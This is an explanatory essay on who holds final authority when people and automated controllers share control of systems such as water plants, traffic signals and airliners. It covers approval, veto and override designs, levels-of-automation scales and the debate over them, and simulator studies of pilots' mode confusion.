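# Who has final authority when people and AI share control of cities, factories and hospitals

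## What final authority means when people and machines share control

When a person and a machine share control of a system, final authority belongs to the one whose command takes effect if they disagree. For example, an autopilot may hold its altitude while the pilot pulls the nose up, an insulin pump may start a dose that the nurse thinks is too large, or software may lengthen a green light on a street that a police officer wants to close. Someone, usually an engineer who worked on the equipment years earlier, has already decided which command will take effect. Most research on how to make that decision comes from airline cockpits.

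Aircraft, pumps and traffic signals are cyber-physical systems, which join computers and physical equipment in one control loop. Software measures something in the world, computes a response and moves a valve or a motor. The US standards institute NIST, in its entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*, lists personalised health care, traffic flow management, smart manufacturing and energy supply among the fields that use these systems. A wrong output has physical effects, which can be harder to undo than an error in a document. For example, nobody can withdraw a dose of insulin once a patient has received it.

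*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines to Sheridan and Verplank, who wrote in 1978 about remotely operated undersea machines. In shared control, human and machine work on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping motor both turn one steering wheel. In traded control, they take turns at the task and hand it over to each other. From the human side, traded control is mostly supervisory control, in which the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, watches and steps in. A driver can use both kinds in one car, sharing control of the steering with steering assistance while trading control of the speed with adaptive cruise control.

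People often use "shared control" more loosely, for any arrangement in which an imperfect machine needs a human. De Winter and colleagues object to this and define the term more strictly. Under their definition a warning light does not share control, because it only advises, and neither does the software that stabilises certain military aircraft, because no pilot could do that task alone. By that standard much of the work in a water plant or a power control room is supervisory. The difference matters for authority because a supervisor may not know when the machine is acting against her intentions, while a driver who shares a steering wheel can feel it turn against her.

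### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Arguments about who is "in charge" tend to confuse four different things: ability, authority, control and responsibility. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) repeats a demand Flemisch's group made in 2012 that these four must fit one another. Ability is having the skill and the means, including time, to perceive a situation, choose an action and perform it. Authority is what a party is allowed to do. Control is having enough actual influence to make the situation develop the way the party prefers. Responsibility means having a duty beforehand and being open to blame afterwards.

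Authority, ability, control and responsibility can easily fall to different parties. An operator asleep in the control room still has authority but controls nothing, while an experienced colleague who could do the job may lack the password. The software that runs the pumps all night has control, but no court can fine it, so the responsibility falls on people. A sensible design gives people no more authority than they are able to use, and no more responsibility than that authority covers. The worst violation is a plant where the automation does everything and the operator takes all the blame. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, warn that if an operator had almost no time to act, it may be unwise to blame her merely because she formally held full authority.

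The rule also has to account for decisions made before the accident, though. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, discuss the philosophers' case of the drunk driver. He cannot steer properly when he crashes, but he is still to blame because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. A manager who puts one operator in charge of three plants overnight is in a similar position.

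Authority also has two layers: permission to work the pump and permission to decide who works it. A controller that may switch itself off and hand the pump to the operator has some of the second kind, even if she can overrule every dose it sets. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the machine runs alone, the human keeps the right to take over, and only one of them has control at a time. Researchers have formulas for when such a switch should happen. For newer AI agents, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that these formulas also account for reversibility, permissions and human availability.

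### Five arrangements at one water plant

A hypothetical plant draws water from a river, doses it with chlorine and sends it through a holding tank to a city. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much makes the water unsafe to drink. An analyser measures the chlorine, a controller computes the dose and a pump delivers it. One morning after heavy rain, the controller computes a dose 50% higher than yesterday's. The operator suspects that mud has fouled the analyser and that yesterday's dose is still fine.

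Under **approval**, the controller's new dose appears on the operator's screen and takes effect only if she accepts it. If she refuses, the dose stays the same. It also stays the same while she is away checking a filter, so if the controller was right, under-treated water flows to the city until she responds. Requiring approval lets a person block the machine's mistakes, but it doesn't prevent harm caused by the person's delay.

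Under a **timed veto**, the dose will rise in ten minutes unless she refuses. Her silence now counts as consent, even though the screen may look nearly the same as before.

With override authority, the operator may replace the controller's dose with her own, but only after the controller has raised it. Her command cannot undo the larger dose that some of the water has already received. If the controller recomputes every minute and restores its own figure, her override lasts no more than a minute.

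Under a **protective limit**, the operator doses by hand and the machine blocks any command above a ceiling, say 4 milligrams per litre. She has final authority only up to that ceiling, even if she has just heard of a sewage spill upstream and wants 6. Airliners have a version of this in their flight-control software, called envelope protection.

Some machines act too fast for anyone to intervene. When a detector senses chlorine gas in the storage room, it shuts the supply valve within a second, and hardly anyone would want to stop it. This arrangement can also arise without anyone choosing it. Flemisch and colleagues cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, to which trading programs contributed at a speed and scale that people could no longer manage. Regulators added rules afterwards.

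Approval, veto and override differ mainly in what happens when the person does not respond. The familiar terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" tend to obscure that difference. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch and colleagues use "in the loop" for a person who directly controls the system, "on the loop" for one who oversees it and can intervene, and "out of the loop" for one whom the system needs only in exceptional situations. These terms describe the person's role but don't specify whose command prevails. The best-known ranking of such arrangements, a ten-level scale that also goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, comes closer to capturing that difference.

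The protective limit needs more explanation, because there the machine overrules the human on purpose. Inagaki and Sheridan compare two kinds, with a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car comes up from behind. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while. Soft protection stiffens the wheel, and a driver who pushes harder gets through. They assume that the machine can err in detecting the driver's action and in judging the traffic, and that the two errors are independent. The chance that each kind prevents a collision is then:

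- hard: P(machine detects the action) × P(machine correctly judges it unsafe)
- soft: the same product × P(driver gives up on meeting resistance)

Hard protection is therefore always at least as good as soft protection at preventing accidents. But whenever the machine mistakes a safe lane change for an unsafe one, both kinds resist it, and only soft protection lets the driver make it anyway.

A hypothetical example from the water plant shows how much that matters. Suppose operators enter 10,000 manual doses, of which 100 are harmful. The machine registers every command, flags 95% of the harmful doses and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. Operators back down from a harmful dose 80% of the time when they meet resistance. A hard ceiling then stops 95 harmful doses and a soft one stops 76. Both also resist 198 sound doses, which operators can still deliver by overriding the soft ceiling but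 not the hard one. The hard ceiling therefore prevents 19 more errors but blocks 198 good commands, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful dose does more than about ten times as much harm as the loss of a sound one. That may well be true for chlorine in drinking water. The 2% rate is the weakest assumption, because the right dose can look wrong during a sewage spill, so false blocks are probably most frequent when they do the most harm.

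People also object more when a machine blocks their action than when it acts for them. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a hard block on a lane change they had begun. The simulated machine never made a mistake, so the drivers' reluctance cannot have come from experiencing its errors.

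### When human authority is real

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) ties final authority over crucial choices to people's ability to reject or alter an AI system's output. In principle, approval, veto and override all meet that description. The paper also sets a stricter test, that human choices must actually shape the outcome. People may fail this test when time is short. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether the human must always have final authority depends on the context, because a person who judges the situation correctly may still have too little time to act.

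For an override the condition is simple to write down:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + the equipment's own delay < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose, again with purely illustrative figures, that the chlorine pump sticks at a dangerous rate. Water takes 30 minutes to pass through the holding tank, and once it enters the city mains nobody can get it back. The analyser takes 3 minutes to register the change, and the outlet valve takes 4 minutes to close. The operator takes 3 minutes to notice the alarm, 8 to test a sample by hand and rule out a faulty analyser, 3 to reach her supervisor and decide, and 2 to give the command. The total is 23 minutes, so her authority is real because she can stop the water with 7 minutes to spare.

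If she covers three plants at night, noticing the problem takes 13 minutes. Her total rises from 23 minutes to 33, and bad water reaches the mains before the valve closes. If she stays at her desk but the city draws more water on a hot afternoon, the tank empties in 20 minutes, and 23 minutes is too slow. Neither change affects the software, the override button or her job description, but either one makes the software's action too fast for anyone to override, possibly without anyone noticing the change.

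Averages can mislead here. If the total averages 23 minutes but exceeds 30 in one fault out of ten, she has no authority in those faults. Satisfying the inequality is also only a minimum requirement. A person with plenty of time can still misread the analyser, or give the wrong command because the system isn't in the mode she thinks it is.

An operator who wants to veto an action must do so before the veto window closes. With the figures above, she needs 16 minutes to notice, check, decide and respond, so a ten-minute window closes 6 minutes too early for a considered refusal. She can refuse without checking, but if she makes a habit of refusing everything she hasn't had time to check, the veto becomes an approval requirement again, with the delays that approval brings.

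### The engineer who is not in the room

People chose the ceiling of 4 milligrams per litre, the ten-minute window, the analyser and the size of the tank. When the operator wants 6 milligrams and the pump stays at 4, the operator is disagreeing with an absent engineer who set the ceiling long ago, rather than with the machine. In their bow-tie chapter, Flemisch and colleagues call this prior or indirect control. People formulate rules and then train other people in them or build them into computers, and the rules apply in later situations. Their example is military rules of engagement.

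The engineer who sets a limit in advance therefore holds authority in the full sense, and sometimes final authority. The time condition applies here too. If the operator can get the limit raised by phoning the engineer, but the call takes an hour, the original limit stays in force throughout any emergency shorter than that.

There is a good case for letting the engineer decide in advance, since the engineer has months to think and the operator has only minutes. But the engineer has to decide without seeing the particular situation. Flemisch and colleagues argue that as the time gap and the complexity grow, the results of indirect control become so unpredictable that most of the people concerned would no longer call it control. That worry seems stronger for a controller that learned its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following written rules. Its designers chose the data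 and the goal but not each response, so they may be as surprised by a response as the operator is.

### Why the evidence starts in the cockpit

Flemisch and colleagues trace the study of controllability to aviation, citing a ten-point scale that Cooper and Harper published in 1969 for rating how an aircraft handles. The scale's central question is "Is it controllable?" Since then, researchers have studied pilots in simulators, surveyed them and analyzed their accidents. Flemisch and colleagues note that mode confusion, which was first a problem in aviation, has now appeared in cars and trucks. It occurs when an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.

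That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reuse the cockpit evidence, but a car, like an airliner, is a vehicle with a person at the controls. An airliner normally has two trained pilots, who often have seconds or minutes to respond. A water operator may have half an hour to respond but two other plants to watch. A nurse has a ward full of patients, and a person with an insulin pump at home may be asleep. Cockpit studies can show that competent people make a certain kind of mistake, and often why. They don't provide the staffing levels, tank volumes or valve delays that go into the time condition elsewhere, and studies of autopilots built from written rules may reveal little about a controller that learned its behaviour. Applying a cockpit finding to a factory, a hospital or a city therefore raises the question of whether it depends on how people attend and decide or on something particular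 to pilots and aircraft.

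## What levels-of-automation scales say about authority, and what they omit

The ten-level scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's undersea research, reported in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). Engineers already had a simpler tool, a 1951 list of what people do better and what machines do better, written by a US committee planning an air traffic control system. A designer could use the list to assign each task to a person or a machine. Unlike the list, a scale of levels can also describe a task in which the machine recommends an action and the person approves it.

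The scale's wording has varied over the years. The table below paraphrases the version reprinted in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014). The first two columns are the scale, and the third is an inference from them.

| Level | What the machine does | Whose choice takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person's |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The person's |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The person's |
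| 4 | Recommends one option | The person's |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | The person's |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person refuses within a limited time | The person's if she refuses in time, otherwise the machine's |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports what it did | The machine's |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | The machine's |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | The machine's |
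| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The machine's |

Cummings reads the scale as mainly about who has authority to make the final decision. That is a fair description of levels 5 to 7, where this authority passes from person to machine. At the water plant, the controller that waits for approval is at level 5, and the one that acts unless a person vetoes it within ten minutes is at level 6.

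The rest of the scale is less informative about authority. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, and override has no level of its own. If an operator is told after the fact that the chlorine dose has gone up, the plant is at level 7 whether or not she has a button to restore the old dose. The protective limit is even harder to place. The operator doses by hand, which suggests level 1, but above 4 milligrams per litre the machine ignores her commands, which suggests level 10. On the scale, a machine gains authority by doing more of the work, but the limit gives it authority while it does almost none.

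### A level for each stage of the work

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. They gave each stage its own level of automation, which shows differences between stages that a single number would hide. For example, a plant might collect its chlorine readings automatically, leave the operator to interpret them and choose a dose, and then deliver that dose automatically.

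The stages also reveal a weakness in approval. Suppose the operator must approve every dose, which puts the decision stage at level 5, but she sees only the analyser's reading and the controller's calculation. If mud has fouled the analyser, she and the controller are working from the same wrong number. She has final authority over the dose but cannot catch the error unless she tests a sample by hand.

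With this extra detail, systems can no longer be ranked in a single order. One plant may heavily automate the gathering and analysis of information and leave the rest to people, while another relies on people to read the instruments and lets a machine choose and deliver the dose, so neither is simply "more automated" than the other. To get a single number again, some researchers combine levels and stages into a degree of automation, which they use mainly to predict how well people perform.

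### Levels for cars and for AI in aviation

The most widely known levels are those for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six in J3016, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). These levels mostly divide duties between the driver and the car. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3, the driver may stop supervising but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the car must reach a fallback state without the driver's help. Researchers have proposed similar scales for surgical robots.

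Level 2 is fairly clear about authority. The 2018 edition, as quoted in *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), requires the system to disengage immediately when the driver requests it. The driver also decides when to switch the system on or off, and must take over the whole driving task immediately whenever necessary. She therefore has full authority and nearly all of the responsibility, but Canellas and Haga object that she may lack the ability. People are poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, and a driver is unlikely to know when to disengage a system whose workings she cannot see. They compare her to a team member who never received the instructions, must finish the job without notice if her teammate stops, and takes all the blame if it goes wrong.

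Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition of J3016 also excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. This gap matters more here because these systems brake or steer while a person is driving, and so may act against her. A car that blocked an unsafe lane change could still be at Level 0. The manufacturer also assigns each feature's level according to what it intended the feature to do, and nobody measures the level on the road. One car can have several features at different levels.

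The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to ranking authority itself. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning has three levels: AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a team, and AI that operates with little or no supervision. EASA divides the middle level into cooperation, where the person keeps full authority, and collaboration, where the person has only partial authority. An airline buying such a system learns more from this than from an SAE-style level, but "partial" doesn't specify which decisions belong to the AI or what happens if the pilot objects to one.

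### One traffic signal, scored twice

A hypothetical traffic signal shows what the scales leave out. Detectors count cars, software estimates the queues, and a controller proposes new green times, which take effect unless an operator in the control room refuses them. The signal is at level 6 on the ten-level scale. On the four-stage model, it is near the top for gathering and analysing information, at level 6 for deciding, and near the top for acting, since the controller switches the lamps itself.

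A port city and a hill city both install this signal, with different settings.

| | Port city | Hill city |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for a refusal | 60 seconds | 8 seconds |
| How long a refusal lasts | Until the operator cancels it | One signal cycle of 90 seconds |
| Who wins if the main-road queue passes 40 cars | The operator | The controller |
| Who may remove the veto | The operator's supervisor | The controller, after 10 minutes without operator input |

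One afternoon, fire engines need to leave a station on the side street. The detectors register no traffic there, so the controller proposes shortening that street's green light. The operator needs 25 seconds to check a camera and decide. In the port city, she rejects the proposal with 35 seconds left, and the side street keeps its green time until she changes it.

In the hill city, the new signal times take effect 17 seconds before the operator has decided whether to accept them. She could refuse by reflex, but she would have to refuse again every cycle, 40 times an hour, to keep her decision in force. While she holds the main road, traffic backs up, and once 40 cars are waiting the controller overrides her. If she had been watching quietly for the ten minutes before the call came in, she would have had no veto.

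Both signals had the same scores. A careful assessor might notice that the hill city's signal sometimes moves to level 7, where it acts first and reports afterwards, and record both levels. But a score of "6, sometimes 7" wouldn't show that the controller makes that change by itself, and so holds the second layer of authority, the power to choose who makes the decisions.

Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, contrasts older automation, which follows fixed rules, with AI systems whose behaviour may change as they learn. Suppose a traffic signal controller proposes two changes an hour when the city installs it and sixty an hour after retraining. The controller is still at level 6 with the same veto settings, but the operator's time for each proposal has fallen from half an hour to one minute.

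### The dispute over whether levels are useful

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the debate over levels of automation. In the opening article, David Kaber of North Carolina State University defended the levels but conceded a good deal to their critics. According to a summary by EE World Online, one criticism he listed was that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. He also accepted that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results.

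Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the scales, arguing that they are useful and that designers should not give them up until somebody has a replacement. He proposed classifying automation more finely, hoping that a more detailed description of who does what would better predict human performance. He had worked on such refinements before in an experiment with Mica Endsley, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used intermediate levels to keep operators involved in a task that designers would otherwise have given entirely to the person or the machine.

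Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, replied that more detail would not help. They gave an empirical reason and a conceptual one. The empirical reason was that the data needed to predict performance from levels barely exist for complex work. The best-known pooled analysis covered 18 studies, only four of which included anyone other than students. They also quoted a 1985 review by Price, which judged that the data did not exist and probably never would. More than thirty years later, they saw no sign that the field could gather them.

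Kaber's critics argue that research can fail because its concepts are wrong, and that more facts won't fix that. They suspect that levels of automation are such a concept. They also reject Kaber's argument about the need for a replacement, because a scale that predicts badly does so whether or not anyone has a better one.

The empirical part seems the stronger of the two. A few studies of professionals found no consistent effect, which could mean that levels don't matter in complex work, or that the effects are too small or too dependent on circumstances for a few studies to detect. These results are a good reason not to rely on the predictions in a safety case, but a weaker reason to call the concept faulty. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that the degree-of-automation model can answer some of Kaber's doubts if researchers simplify it in some respects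 and elaborate it in others.

Sheridan claimed less for the scale than many of its users did. Canellas and Haga cite his 2018 comment that he never intended levels as "a prescription for designing automation", and that the driving levels are an example of levels that don't suit their context. EE World Online quotes him doubting that a science of dividing work between people and machines is achievable, and expecting designers to keep relying on experience and trial and error.

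Most of this dispute is about predicting whether a higher level makes people slower, busier or less aware of what the system is doing. Even a scale that predicted these effects perfectly would not settle whose command should prevail. Jamieson and Skraaning faced this problem when they helped plan how crews would run highly automated nuclear plants. They needed to know whether a crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. These are partly questions about who may give it orders, and Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on them in research on levels.

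### What airlines and drilling engineers found

In 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, a joint government and industry group, reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that several airlines had written policies that rigidly defined levels of cockpit automation and arranged them in a simple hierarchy. After training pilots and flying under these policies, several airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist, because pilots select the features of an automatic flight system independently and in different combinations.

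When automated features can be combined, the combinations are hard to rank on a single scale. Suppose a pilot could freely switch four features on or off: the autopilot, which flies the aircraft; the flight director, which shows the pilot where to steer; the autothrottle, which sets engine power; and the flight management system, which computes a programmed route. There are 16 combinations, and therefore 120 pairs to compare. In 65 of those pairs, one combination has every feature the other has and at least one more, so it is reasonable to call it higher. In the other 55, such as the autopilot alone and the autothrottle alone, each combination has a feature the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other. Real aircraft don't allow some combinations, but each feature also has several modes, which makes ranking harder still.

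The problem matters in practice when a pilot is confused about what the automation is doing. Some airlines told pilots to turn everything off and fly manually, in effect dropping to the bottom level. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft and situations it may be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on.

The airlines that gave up rigid levels let pilots choose whatever combination of automated systems suited the situation, which moved some authority from the people who write the manual to the pilots. Other airlines still required the highest level of automation possible in the circumstances, and the working group found no single best policy. ACT ARC, a later FAA advisory committee, used the 2013 report as a starting point for *Recommendation 16-10*, which deals with policy for managing the aircraft's flight path.

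This finding rests on interviews and background documents. The working group did not count how many airlines changed their approach or compare their safety before and after. The interviews are good evidence that the hierarchy was awkward to use, but they don't show whether flights became safer without it.

Drilling engineers reached a similar verdict at a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014. Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger presented Sheridan and Verplank's levels along with Endsley and Kaber's. The society's drilling automation section had been reviewing the idea of levels over its previous five or six meetings. When Chapman asked whether anyone there found it useful, nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was in the audience, checked that he had understood, and Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction and not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling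 automation.

This is an anecdote from a leading critic of levels, but the engineers discussed the idea in several meetings before rejecting it. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the same difficulty in process plants, where protective devices, controllers and scripts work together and assigning a single level to the whole is largely guesswork. Similarly, the water plant's dosing controller may be at level 5 while its gas valve is at level 7 or above, so an average would not describe either accurately.

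### Human control as a separate dimension

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed drawing human control and automation as two separate axes, so that a system could be high on both. On a single scale, more automation seems to mean less human control. A modern digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and can change the settings. An airbag is also highly automated, but it gives the person in the seat no control over when it inflates.

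Shneiderman's chart describes the two traffic signals better. They are equally automated, but the port city's operator has more control, so the chart would put them in different places. It also gives designers a goal other than reducing automation. The hill city could lengthen its veto window, let refusals last and keep the controller from removing the veto without taking work away from the software.

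But using two axes does not resolve the conflict when the operator wants green on the side street and the controller wants red. The signal can show only one colour at a time, so only one party's command can take effect. The chart also combines how long the operator has to veto an action, how long a refusal stays in force and the right to change the level of automation into a single score for "human control", so two systems could have the same score for quite different reasons.

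Xu responds to the conflict with a general rule that people must keep ultimate authority, even when an AI system works as a collaborator. Comparing old and new systems, Xu says that people were always the final decision makers in conventional automation. This oversimplifies, because the water plant's gas valve and fixed dose ceiling both override people's decisions without any AI.

### Where a level still helps

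Some people who teach and build these systems still defend levels. Cummings, who spent more than a decade trying to get engineers to consider the human operator early in a design, credits levels with helping them picture the range of possible designs and giving them terms for debating it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels may support useful predictions for simple work of the kind students can learn in a few hours. They observe that in complex work the abstraction may not last beyond the conceptual stage of a design.

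It is still useful to ask at the conceptual stage whether a machine should be at level 5, 6 or 7. A city that asks this before buying a signal will learn whether its operator's silence counts as refusal or consent. It can then specify in the contract how long the operator has to veto an action, whose decision prevails in a conflict, and who may change the level. If the contract gave only a level number, the supplier would decide these things.

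Levels of automation are less useful for deciding who should have final authority. Cummings came to prefer a framework for this that sorts tasks by the kind of thinking they need and how much uncertainty surrounds them. Much of the work in a process plant suits automation because the rules are well established and the sensors are reliable. Route planning suits it less well because an accident or bad weather can spoil a route that the software computed correctly from the information it had. On this view, the case for giving the operator final authority is strongest where she can know something the sensors cannot detect, such as that a fire engine is about to pull out into an empty street.

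## Simulator experiments on mode confusion in airline cockpits

A flight management system is a set of computers that can steer an airliner, control its climb and set its engine power for most of a flight. Pilots use a keyboard and screen to enter a route, which is a list of points with planned altitudes and speeds. They use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to set a single heading, altitude, airspeed or rate of climb, often because an air traffic controller has just asked for it.

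The active mode determines which of these instructions the aircraft follows. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a 2004 Boeing report quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). Four of them come up repeatedly in the experiments.

| Mode | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|
| Vertical navigation | Follows the altitudes and speeds in the typed route |
| Level change | Climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel while holding an airspeed |
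| Vertical speed | Holds the rate of climb or descent set on the panel |
| Approach | Follows two radio beams to the runway, the localiser for direction and the glideslope for descent |

The same entry can mean different things in different modes. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes an aircraft on which pilots enter either a rate or an angle of descent through the same window. A rate of 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same there as an angle of 2.5 degrees, but at 140 knots that angle gives a descent of only about 620 feet a minute.

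The system also changes modes by itself. When the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding altitude. If the pilot has set a climb rate so high that the aircraft is losing too much speed, the system switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. In that case an engineer's rule overrides the pilot's instruction, as the dose ceiling does at the water plant.

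### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to know how well pilots understood these modes. They had already collected airline pilots' accounts of surprises and watched ten crews retrain for the Boeing 737-300. They put the situations that had caused trouble into one simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco.

Twenty airline pilots flew the simulated flight one at a time, for about 60 minutes each. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service and averaged about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, while the other six were finishing their training. They sat in a part-task trainer, a stationary cockpit with working instruments, which the airline used to teach the flight management system. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control. An observer behind them introduced failures and recorded what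 the pilot did. During quiet periods, the pilots also answered questions about events that there was no time to include in the flight.

Fewer than six of the pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, flying a holding pattern or setting up an approach. They did much worse in rarer situations. In one, the aircraft is in approach mode and has locked on to both beams when a controller asks for a different heading and altitude, perhaps to avoid another aircraft. Selecting another mode normally works, but here it has no effect. The pilot can leave approach mode only by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, or retuning the navigation radio.

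Three of the 20 pilots could name all three ways to cancel approach mode, and another three could name two. Seven gave a mix of correct and incorrect methods, and the remaining seven knew none. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would cancel the mode. The designers left the pilot final authority over approach mode, but she can use it only if she knows which commands the system accepts at that moment. If another aircraft is approaching, she may not have time to find a working command by trial and error.

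Near the end of the flight, at about 3,000 feet, the glideslope signal failed. The glideslope indication and the bars that guide steering vanished from the display directly in front of the pilot, while the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The only other warning was a flag on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though nobody timed them. An aircraft descending at an ordinary 700 feet a minute covers 3,000 feet in just over four minutes.

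Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees typed in new instructions at least once and then forgot to engage the mode that would carry them out. They made this error nine times in total, while two of the 14 experienced pilots made it once each. But the two groups differed clearly on only three tasks, probably because the other difficult situations are too rare in service for pilots to learn from them. After the flight, one participant reported having been unaware of a gap in their own knowledge.

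Experienced pilots had also learned when to avoid the more automated modes. When asked to join a radio course soon after takeoff, 13 of the 14 experienced pilots used the knobs and buttons, while five of the six trainees used the typed route. At 29,000 feet, with time to spare, 11 of the 14 preferred to type. Sarter and Woods note that the modes controlled from the panel mostly respond to direct commands and don't start their own sequences. Choosing them near the ground gives experienced pilots more control over when the mode changes.

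### Who controls the throttles below 64 knots

The clearest problem of authority involved the autothrottle, a motor that moves the throttle levers. Just before takeoff, each of the 20 pilots had to explain how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines' thrust and braking by hand, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle.

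| Airspeed during takeoff | Mode display | What happens if the pilot pulls the throttles back and lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Below 64 knots | N1 (the engine speed used to set thrust) | The autothrottle pushes them forward to takeoff power again |
| 64 knots and above | THR HOLD (throttle hold) | They stay where the pilot put them |

Below 64 knots, a pilot who leaves the autothrottle connected can override it only while she holds the levers back. At 64 knots and above, her command prevails. Final authority over engine power therefore passes from the autothrottle to the pilot as the aircraft accelerates, although neither does anything to transfer it. The pilot can detect the change only by reading a short label or already knowing the rule.

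The pilot keeps the second layer of authority throughout, because she can disconnect the autothrottle and take full control of the levers. At 40 knots, though, she has to disconnect it before moving the levers by hand has much effect. A level of automation wouldn't capture this difference, since the autothrottle provides takeoff power both below and above 64 knots.

When the experimenters asked directly about disconnecting the autothrottle, three of the 16 realised that they had missed a step. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand as a precaution. Of the four who had answered correctly at once, one thought the step was merely standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. Only three of the 20 pilots therefore gave both the right action and the right reason unprompted. Another three understood how the autothrottle behaved but failed to apply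 that knowledge, which psychologists call inert knowledge.

These pilots were answering a question, not actually aborting a takeoff. In a real abort, a pilot with her hand on the levers might feel them push forward and respond. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots would hold the levers back, because someone who doesn't know the levers will move has no reason to guard against it. That seems plausible for the first second or two, but she might still correct the error once the levers started moving. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in pilots' knowledge, but weaker evidence of what would happen on a runway.

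### How a pilot loses track of the mode

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argue that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide. The automation acts without an immediate command, the pilot's understanding of it has a gap, and the displays give little indication of what it is doing or will do next. A climb to a new altitude shows how these conditions produce an error:

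1. As the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the system switches by itself from climbing to capturing that altitude.
2. A short label on the mode display changes and flashes.
3. A controller now assigns a lower altitude, which the aircraft has already passed. The pilot sets it on the panel and expects the aircraft to level off. She doesn't know that the system ignores new altitudes in capture mode.
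4. The aircraft keeps climbing, and she learns from the altimeter or the controller that something is wrong.

According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover the problem in this last way, from what the aircraft does rather than from the display. This affects the time condition for a real override, because the time to notice becomes the time the aircraft takes to go visibly wrong instead of the time it takes to read a label.

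Weak displays and gaps in knowledge also reinforce each other. A pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change has no reason to look for the change, and if she doesn't see it, she can't learn that it happens.

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe measured the knowledge gap by giving airline pilots written descriptions of five surprises, including the altitude case, and asking what had caused them. They analysed 178 questionnaires, each covering three of the five surprises. The percentages are for pilots whose explanations of a case were all acceptable.

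| Surprise | Pilots who explained it correctly |
|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the localiser after a sharp turn | 83% |
| It ignores a new altitude during capture | 49% |
| It ignores a turn command just after takeoff | 48% |
| It fails to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| It misses the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots did best on questions about difficulties that also arise when flying by hand, such as overshooting the localiser after meeting it too fast and at too sharp an angle. They did worst on questions whose answers depended on calculations that the computer doesn't show. Neither flying hours nor experience with automation predicted who would do well. The test was on paper, with no instruments to consult, so it measured what pilots could recall and not what they might work out in a cockpit.

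### Mode changes that pilots did not see

Boeing's display briefly drew a green box around each new mode to make it more noticeable, but Rosenkrans reports that the company's researchers estimated pilots still missed 30 to 40% of the changes. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display showed each change in the normal way, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended flight path. Many missed mode changes are harmless, so these deviations are more worrying than Boeing's estimate.

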